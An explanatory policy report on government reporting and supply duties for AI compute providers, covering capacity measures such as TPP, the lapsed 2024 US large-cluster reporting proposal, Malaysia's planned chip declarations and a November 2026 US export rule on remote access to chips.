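# Requiring compute providers to report their capacity and supply it to governments

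## What reporting and supply duties would ask of a compute provider

A provider of computing power, or "compute", is an organisation that runs data centres with specialised chips for artificial intelligence (AI), either for its own use or to rent out. Governments have begun to ask providers what capacity they hold, and some have legal powers that could oblige providers to hand over part of it. A reporting duty legally obliges a provider to tell a governing body (a government, an agency or an international authority) what capacity it holds, where that capacity is and sometimes who uses it. A supply duty is a legal or contractual obligation to make capacity available when the governing body calls for it.

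The largest providers, known as "hyperscalers", are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimates that these five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some mostly rent out their chips, while Meta mostly uses its own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds as compute providers, because a company could otherwise escape a rule by calling its use internal.

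The companies that build the best-known AI models are often customers of compute providers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A list of chip owners is therefore a poor guide to who trains models.

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The facility also has network switches, storage, chillers, backup diesel generators and a connection to the grid or a nearby power plant.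 Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's specifications that the whole facility draws about 2.4 watts at peak for every watt that goes to the chips. A chip cannot run without its share of power, cooling and cabling, so a count of chips alone can overstate what a site can do.

### Why governments want to see the capacity, or use it

The safety argument starts from the scale of training. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one place, which few organisations can afford and none can easily hide. Heim and colleagues point out that governments otherwise rely on AI companies' reports about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A provider's billing records and basic hardware data could probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, but they could not show what data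 the model learned from or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would go further, adding regular usage reports to auditors and inspections whose findings should match the reports, so that no company could carry out a large training run in secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI work, and governments cannot switch off chips they have not located. All of this assumes that advanced AI will keep needing huge, concentrated clusters. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would greatly weaken the case.

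Export control is a different reason to require reporting. The United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but for some years those companies appeared free to rent time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers as this trade grew. Customs records show where a chip went but not who is using it over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a United States rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

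Defence and national security give governments a more direct reason to want to use the capacity. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, stresses how much public bodies already depend on rented computing, noting that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. Others imagine the state developing AI. Belfield sketches a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms that would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. Barnett and Scher consider a purely American national project and judge it unacceptably dangerous. Either project would need very large clusters of connected chips, and private companies now hold most of these clusters.

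Other proposals address scarcity. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that state commissions oversee cloud companies as they oversee electricity firms, with open prices and equal treatment of customers. Heim and colleagues see a milder use for the information, in which aggregated usage figures would help governments decide where public computing programmes should direct their resources. Export law also reflects concern about scarcity. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter seeking a licence to send certain advanced chips to China must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States.

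### Why supplying depends on reporting

A reporting duty would require a provider to do paperwork and disclose some confidential information, while a supply duty would require it to give up chips it would otherwise have used or sold. A government can impose a reporting duty alone, but a supply duty is hard to enforce without reports. If an agency orders 16,000 chips and the provider replies that none are free, the agency cannot tell whether this is true, or pick out a better-placed provider, unless it already knows what each provider holds and has promised to others. Linking the two duties also gives a provider a reason to report fewer chips if it expects its report to lead to an order.

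Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping, in which the provider keeps the information and hands it over only when a law or a warrant requires it. Record keeping may be enough for investigators reconstructing an incident, but it is little help to an agency that needs chips at short notice.

Unless providers have a legal duty to report their capacity, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a database that the group compiles from satellite images, building permits and other public sources. The 13 large American sites in it hold about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Satellite images show cooling units and generators clearly, but not who the customers are. Even an annual report could be badly out of date before the next one arrived, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's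 computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

It is harder to decide what a report should count, because "capacity" has at least three meanings. Installed capacity is everything the provider holds, measured by the chips' rated performance. Available capacity is the part that works and is not already committed. Deliverable capacity is what the provider can supply to a given user, in usable form, by a given time, so it can't be calculated until the user and time are specified.

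A compute provider can own far more capacity than its own AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had access to the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025. Google rents the rest to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the company.

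### One chip, several speeds

The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is one that the chip stores in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision and faster arithmetic. (FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of work, as distance is to speed.) The same chip therefore has a different FLOP/s for each number format. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 yields these figures:

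| Number format | Trillion operations per second | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 2,176 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | about 990 | about 15,800 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 15,800 |

For the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, Nvidia advertises twice the speeds in the table, assuming that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, a technique known as sparsity. A provider could therefore report that one H100 performs 34 trillion operations per second or 3,958 trillion, and both figures would match Nvidia's specifications. The choice can decide whether a rule applies. The United States reporting rule for large clusters sets a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. At the speeds in the table, a hundred thousand H100s fall just short of that threshold if one counts 16-bit operations and reach nearly double it if one counts 8-bit operations.

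Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules, removes much of this ambiguity. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau is the office of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It starts from the basic step of AI arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that step as two operations. The formula is

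TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of such steps per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. One adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If different formats give different totals, the highest counts, and speeds that depend on sparsity do not count. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP, one of the bureau's main thresholds, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100 comes to about 15,800 either way.

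TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. A fast chip can still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the Federal Register rule caps both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, at 6,500 gigabytes per second for the chips it covers.

### A request for 16,000 chips

A hypothetical provider has 100,000 H100 chips at four sites. The shares below are illustrative. Installed capacity is all 100,000 chips, or about 1.6 billion TPP. On the day in question, 4,000 chips are faulty or under repair, which leaves 96,000. Of those, 60,000 are committed under long contracts, and the provider is using another 18,000 to train and run its own models. Available capacity is the remaining 18,000.

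A ministry might ask a provider with 18,000 free chips for 16,000 connected chips for 30 days. At peak 16-bit speed, that amounts to about 4 × 10^25 operations, twice the figure Belfield gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, although real jobs run well below peak. The provider has enough free chips in total, but they are spread across four sites, with 7,000 at the largest and 5,000, 4,000 and 2,000 at the others. Heim and colleagues note that, with the technology of 2024, training a large model required chips in the same location. If the ministry's job is of that kind, the provider could not meet the request today.

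The provider may be able to fill the request if the government can wait. Suppose one of the provider's own training runs occupies 10,000 chips at the largest site and will end in 12 days. The site will then have 17,000 free chips, enough to cover the request and leave 1,000 spares to replace those that fail during the month. The accurate reply is "none today, 16,000 in 12 days", but only if the provider postpones whatever it had planned to run next.

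Available capacity also depends on whether the provider's own work counts as a commitment. If it does not, the figure in the example doubles to 36,000 chips without any change in the data centres. If it does, a provider that would rather not supply anyone can reduce what it has available by starting more projects of its own when it sees a request coming. The drafters of a rule have to pick one definition, and providers will adjust to it.

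### Why free chips may be the wrong chips

Nie and colleagues describe compute as highly quantifiable and meterable, and they want regulation to push it towards a uniform commodity. They are right that it can be metered, since providers already bill for usage, but computing products metered in the same units are often poor substitutes for each other.

Chips differ in memory, bandwidth and software. Epoch AI converts them all into H100 equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, but cautions that the usefulness of a given number of equivalents depends on the chip and the task. The conversion works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Software written for Nvidia's chips generally needs adapting to run well on Google's own chips, called TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents. An official who adds Google's total to Microsoft's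 therefore gets a sum that few single users could use in full.

The location of chips matters for reasons other than the network. Ramzanali observes that large datasets take a long time to move and that cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, so a user whose data is with one provider cannot quickly switch to available chips at another. Some users also face legal limits on where their data may go. American companies that handle arms-related data, for example, must keep it from foreign persons. A defence ministry can use chips only if the building that houses them and the staff who run them meet its security standard. If the 17,000 chips in the example are in a building that has not passed the checks, the deliverable capacity for the ministry is again zero.

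Computing time also cannot be stored the way grain can, because a chip left idle on Monday does no extra work on Tuesday. No provider can therefore set aside the ministry's 11.5 million chip-hours in advance. It can leave chips idle, or it can fill them with work it can interrupt at short notice, which customers will buy only at a discount. A duty to supply compute quickly therefore requires providers to hold a reserve, and the law has to settle who pays for it.

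### The tools of a governing body

Governments have seven main tools for learning about capacity or getting hold of it:

- Registration puts providers above a certain size, and their sites, on an official list.
- Periodic reports oblige providers to state at fixed intervals what they hold and, in some schemes, who uses it.
- Inspection lets officials or auditors compare the reports with the machines.
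- A priority order, the instrument of the United States Defense Production Act, is one that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other orders.
- Allocation is a decision by an authority on who receives how much of a scarce good.
- Paid standby is a contract under which the governing body pays a provider in advance to keep capacity ready, usually with a penalty if the provider fails to deliver.
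- Requisition is the compulsory taking of equipment, or of its use, by the state, normally with compensation.

The tools for securing capacity differ in which chips they reach and who bears the cost. With paid standby, the invented provider would have kept 16,000 connected chips ready from the start, and the ministry would have paid for them even in months when it did not need them. A priority order costs the ministry nothing until it calls on the capacity. The ministry could then clear the largest site on the first day, either by stopping the provider's own training run 12 days early or by displacing customers with long contracts, who would bear much of the cost.

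## The United States reporting rule for large computing clusters, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States came close to requiring the owners of its largest computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The attempt began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. They would report their training plans, how they protected the finished models and the results of their safety tests. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster". They would report its existence, its location and the total computing power available in it. The order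 measured a cluster by its theoretical maximum speed, so "available" power meant installed capacity, whether or not it was in use.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a pilot, a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The survey was not clearly aimed at firms that only owned large clusters and rented them out. In September the bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring both developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the plan. The Federal Register (2024) published the full text on 11 September, and the public had until 11 October to comment.

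### From the first notice to the last question

The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have covered universities and research centres as well as companies. An American firm would therefore have had to report a cluster in Ireland that it ran through a branch, but apparently not one owned by a separate Irish subsidiary.

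Two activities triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second connecting its machines and a theoretical maximum speed for AI training above 10^20 operations per second.

Suppose a provider planned to switch on such a cluster on 1 October 2025. Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered the following six months, so the provider would first have told the bureau about the cluster by email on 15 April. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the provider would have had 30 days to answer. If the bureau found a filing incomplete, the provider had 14 days to send a more complete one. It then had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could ask for an extension. The proposal set no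 deadline for the bureau. A provider with nothing new to report still had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

The new section named no penalty, but the law behind it, the Defense Production Act, punishes a wilful failure to report with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would have been negligible for a company that had just bought 100,000 chips, so the deterrent would have come mostly from the risk of prosecution.

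The draft said little about the clusters themselves. It listed four topics that the bureau's questions had to cover, all of them about AI models. The bureau could also have asked for a cluster's location and computing power, as the order required, but the new section did not guarantee that it would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a fifth topic on clusters (MIRI, 2024), with questions about the number and type of chips, the connections between them, power use, expansion plans and the share of work that went to training. Some of those answers would have helped an agency judge whether a cluster suited a particular job, but the proposed questions did not cover how many chips were uncommitted.

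Industry groups also noted that the order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the proposed rule's trigger was acquiring one. The bureau explained that firms would file for as long as they met the requirements, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company must report the same cluster again every quarter. In its formal comment, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, asked that owners be allowed simply to confirm that a cluster was still running (CCIA, 2024). The government would have needed a clear answer to know which clusters existed on a given date, because those already running in 2024 would not be new acquisitions.

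### How many chips make a large cluster

A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches the threshold of 10^20 operations per second if each chip performs 10^15. Nvidia's H100 is almost exactly that fast in 16-bit arithmetic, but how many chips are needed depends on the number format and on how sparsity is treated.

| How the operations are counted | H100s needed to reach 10^20 per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 1.5 million |
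| 16-bit | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | about 25,300 |

The proposal excluded sparsity, which the order had not mentioned, from the calculation of computing capacity. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without the second rule, an owner could have counted the pair as one operation and had twice as many chips before having to report.

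The rule referred to "integer or floating-point operations" for AI training without specifying a bit length. An owner of 75,000 H100s could argue that its cluster was well under the limit because its customers trained in 16-bit formats. An official could reply that the chip's theoretical maximum is its 8-bit speed, which puts the same cluster about 50 percent over. The bureau's own export rules already used a measure that accounts for bit length, total processing performance (TPP). A limit of 1.6 billion TPP would have meant about 101,000 H100s in either format.

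Some critics wanted to drop computing power as a trigger for reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that a model trained with little compute can be more dangerous than one trained with a lot, and that reporting should depend on performance. This is a reasonable objection to the threshold for models, but it does not apply to the one for clusters, because a cluster has no abilities to test and its computing power is what the government wanted to know. MIRI accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities but knew of no better one. It argued that the thresholds might have to fall over time, because the compute needed to reach the same performance was halving roughly every eight months.

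The cluster threshold was also loose by the proposal's own standard. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would finish a 10^26-operation training run in less than 12 days, or in about five weeks at a third of peak speed. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggests that 10^19 might be a better limit, since a cluster of that size could complete the run in roughly a quarter of a year. Such a cluster would have about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 5,000 at 8-bit.

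### Splitting a cluster

The order had defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal dropped the single data centre condition and raised the network speed to 300. The first change widened the rule, because machines in neighbouring buildings with a fast enough link would count as one cluster, and an owner could no longer avoid reporting by dividing machines between buildings. The second narrowed it, because a large cluster on a 200-gigabit network would no longer be covered. The draft also left unclear whether the figure meant the speed of one link or the combined speed of all of a machine's links. A machine with eight links of 200 gigabits each would exceed the threshold only if the speeds were added together.

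Both definitions use the phrase "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. To split a cluster, an owner therefore had to slow down every path between its parts. This would hamper a company training one huge model, because the chips exchange data constantly, but it would have little effect on a cloud provider with hundreds of smaller customers.

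Neither definition added up the clusters of a single owner. A provider could hold a million H100s in 20 separate networks of 50,000 and have no cluster to report, even under the stricter 8-bit count. The provider in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips at four sites, would also have had nothing to report unless one site held more than half of them or fast links joined the sites. Either provider could have chosen its layout for ordinary commercial reasons. The reports would have been a badly incomplete measure of the country's compute.

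The model trigger would have caught some dangerous training that the cluster trigger missed, because an American developer using a smaller cluster for a run of 10^26 operations would have had to report the run itself. But a foreign developer renting the same chips was generally not covered, and the draft did not require the provider to report a customer's training. MIRI wanted providers to report identity information on customers who bought significant amounts of compute, including those below the reporting threshold, whose size might be a sign of evasion. The Future of Life Institute proposed that chipmakers report large sales and that data centres report the type and number of chips they held. Sales reports would be harder to game, because the chipmaker knows how many chips it shipped however the buyer networks them, but they become less reliable once buyers resell the chips.

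### Whether a survey power can support permanent reports

The bureau relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that also lets the government order companies to supply goods and services. Section 705 authorises the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and records, and to inspect premises, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the bureau.

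Agencies had mostly used the section for surveys of limited duration. Typically, the government sends questionnaires to an industry, writes an assessment and stops (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). The bureau had assessed the AI industry this way in 1994. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, had no end date, and its questions could change from quarter to quarter.

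The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposed reporting rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to withdraw it. The group argued that the Act is an emergency statute that governments should not use in ordinary times for purposes not directly linked to defence production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection in 1992, when he complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

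Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, answers that nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single round. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure, homeland security, energy and space. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes that have little to do with weapons, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

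Bullock has the stronger argument on frequency, because the section mentions reports and record keeping separately from industry studies, and people normally keep records continuously. The purpose requirement is harder to meet, because the information has to help the government administer the Act. A list of large clusters meets it easily, since the chips are productive capacity that the government might want to expand or call on. Safety-test results fit less well. To justify collecting them, the bureau had to argue that the defence industry would soon build AI models into military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, and so needed to know that the models were reliable. A rule limited to clusters would have had a stronger legal basis than the one the bureau proposed.

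No court settled the question. Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company with something to report, and the leading AI companies showed little interest in suing. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and secure handling of the data, while OpenAI wanted the bureau to ask only for standardised, security-related information, but neither objected to mandatory reports as such.

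### The cost in hours

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 firms and 83 hours a report.

Every trade association thought this estimate of the work was too low. CCIA said that it "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) favoured reports once or twice a year. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports and said that each one would need infrastructure staff, model developers, safety testers, lawyers and the business teams that forecast customers' demand. The forecasts would be difficult for a provider because its plans for the next six months can depend on unsigned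 contracts.

None of the three associations offered its own estimate. Even if the bureau's figure was ten times too low, each firm would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, a small expense compared with the cost of a cluster this size. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, which supports the proposal, makes the same comparison with the cost of running clusters.

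Each notice covered the next six months, so quarterly reports would normally have shown a planned cluster twice. Half-yearly reports would still have covered the whole year, but a plan made the day after a filing could have gone unreported for six months instead of three. MIRI considered anything less frequent than half-yearly reporting insufficient. It also wanted firms to report major unplanned developments promptly, for example within one business week, so that nobody could gain by starting a risky project just after a deadline.

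### One inbox for everyone's facilities

The bureau wanted firms to email their notices, though it recognised that the information was extremely sensitive and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it. SIIA objected that sending a locked attachment and its password in separate emails protects nothing if an intruder can read the inbox. It pointed to recent breaches of government-held data and asked for an isolated system with strict limits on access and copying. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect the data, particularly from China, after the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon hacking campaigns.

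Agencies usually answer comments when they issue a final rule, but the bureau did not issue one, so its only answers are those in the proposal itself. The proposal promised to treat everything the bureau received as confidential business information, which section 705 forbids it to publish unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. The associations also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. Such protections address the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors through official channels, but they do not prevent theft.

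The harm from a theft of the reported data would depend on what the reports contained. Very large clusters are already hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them, with cooling and other equipment, need roughly 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI already tracks large sites by satellite. The bureau also meant to ask how companies protected their training runs and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those answers, collected for every leading American developer, would be far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a list of addresses.

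In its comment, MIRI warned that a leak would be a serious security liability for data centres and proposed tiers of secrecy. Yet it also wanted providers to report which staff could reach the hardware, how they monitored users and where someone could shut a cluster down. These details would help a saboteur as much as they would help the government in an emergency. The rule could have put only the size and location of clusters in the central register and left security plans with the providers for officials to read during on-site inspections, which Section 705 already allows.

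### What became of the proposal

Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705 or the earlier delegation.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage. A 2026 summary of a later agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove a formal withdrawal, and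 the proposal most likely just lapsed.

At the end of 2026, neither federal nor state law appears to impose a general duty to report large computing clusters. Federal reporting on chips comes mainly through export controls and concerns foreign or higher-risk customers. In 2026 Congress discussed a broader AI bill, the Great American AI Act. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), written in June when the bill was still a draft, describes a plan to give a Commerce Department centre a central role in evaluating AI and handling incident reports.

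The states have gone further than Congress, but only in regulating AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that California and New York had enacted laws on frontier models, and that a similar Illinois bill, the only one of the three to require outside audits, was awaiting the governor's signature in June. These measures require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't require any reports from a company that rents out 100,000 chips but trains no such model.

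## Chip declarations in Malaysia and the November 2026 United States export rule

Malaysia plans to enact the kind of reporting duty that the United States let lapse. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, its minister of investment, trade and industry, said the law would require data centres to declare their chips. Four days later the United States released an export rule that pushes chip sellers and foreign data centres to find out who is using such chips. Both governments were responding to allegations that Chinese companies were obtaining advanced chips, or access to them, through Southeast Asia.

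### What Malaysian data centres would declare

According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would have to disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import, how much power they use, where their facilities are, who runs them and which hyperscalers are their customers. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running, and the government wants to monitor them for as long as they operate instead of checking them only at approval.

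Johari was concerned about smuggling. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia has had rules on the export of American AI chips since July 2025, but officials can enforce them only if they learn that a chip has left the country. Some days later, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quoted Johari as saying he had not yet seen documents showing that any tenant had traded the chips.

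He then narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only GPUs that are subject to United States export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That is reasonable for catching smugglers, since there is little reason to smuggle chips that anyone may buy. But it makes Malaysia's declarations depend on a list that the United States can change, and the declared total would leave out part of Malaysia's computing capacity.

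The declarations would also count chips imported rather than chips installed. If an operator imports 5,000 GPUs one year and 2,000 the next, scraps 1,000 and moves 500 to another site, its declarations will total 7,000, but the original site will have 5,500. Unless operators also have to report chips they scrap or move elsewhere, the official figure will exceed installed capacity by more each year. The announced plan does not require operators to report how many chips are available or to supply computing capacity to anyone.

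The Digital Ministry is drafting the law, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. Meanwhile, Johari's ministry is gathering customer information, but in late November it still had no details from operators about their customers based in China.

### The American rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had proposed the cluster rule in 2024, issued the United States rule. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip exports. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still inviting comments.

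The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. The capacity can be at one data centre or spread across several that work as a single pool. BIS decides applications case by case.

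A change in how a data centre uses its chips can also require a licence. For example, an operator in Malaysia whose 2,000 H100s serve only local banks would need a licence to start renting 800 of them to a Chinese company, even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States because nobody has exported their chips, according to The National Law Review.

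BIS also interprets a 2023 control as covering any data centre that gives more than half of its compute to such a company. For example, a site with 600 H100s that rents 400 of them to a Chinese firm provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is well under the new limit but is two thirds of the site's capacity. Under BIS's interpretation, exporting those chips already required a licence before the new rule.

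Data centres already serving these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says that applying by then is not enough. The duty applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies on time and gets no answer.

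Under the rule, sellers are expected to obtain information on how the data centre screens its customers, including whether any customer has owners or controllers in the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS had already told exporters to treat a buyer that would not disclose its headquarters as a warning sign, and the new rule extends the inquiry to the buyer's customers.

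The rule requires regular reports only on exports to firms that Washington trusts more. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. To use that exclusion, the supplier must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report must cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

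These reports could give BIS a fairly exact list of the chips that American firms receive in the five countries. Because the reports cover transactions, BIS would have to work out what a company still holds and would not learn which chips are working or idle. The reports also omit chips that arrived before November 2026.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it.

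### From 12 million TPP to 758 chips

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay just below the limit, at 11,984,824 TPP. The 758th takes it to 12,000,656. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, as these figures from The National Law Review show:

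| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small amount of computing power. The abandoned cluster rule would have applied at about 101,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations. At peak speed, 758 H100s would need about ten months for a training run the size of GPT-4's and more than four years for one of 10^26 operations. With cooling and other equipment, they draw roughly 1.3 megawatts. In 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The low threshold makes it harder for a company to stay below the limit by splitting its rentals among many providers, but it also covers many ordinary commercial customers.

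The rule is also unclear, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, on whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre would have about 7.9 million TPP each, which is under the limit, but about 15.8 million together, which is over it.

### Why the operator may not know the answer

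Both governments want to know who uses the chips, but the company they ask may not know. Many data centres are "colocation" sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Suppose a landlord in the Malaysian state of Johor leases a hall to a firm from Singapore. The firm installs 1,600 H100s and rents 900 of them to a reseller in Dubai, which sells the time to a games studio whose parent company is in Shenzhen.

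The landlord knows its tenant and the size of the electricity bill. The Singaporean firm knows how many chips it has but deals only with the reseller, which knows the studio but may never have asked who owns it. The studio has more than 12 million TPP, so the Singaporean firm needs an American licence because it possesses the chips, even though it has never dealt with the studio. If Malaysia treats the landlord as the operator, the company that knows least about the chips will make the declaration.

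Confidentiality makes disclosure harder. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Star newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients and had never had to identify them. Tan wanted the authorities to set up a secure reporting channel first. Under the American rule, operators may have to renegotiate their contracts, and their customers may then have to do the same with their own customers.

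Presuming knowledge when information is missing gives everyone in the supply chain a reason to ask questions, since a data centre that can't answer may lose its supply of chips, but it does not ensure that the answers are true. A reseller or a shell company can falsely state that none of its customers has a Chinese parent company. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that some restricted chips reached China through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

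### Checking declarations against sales records

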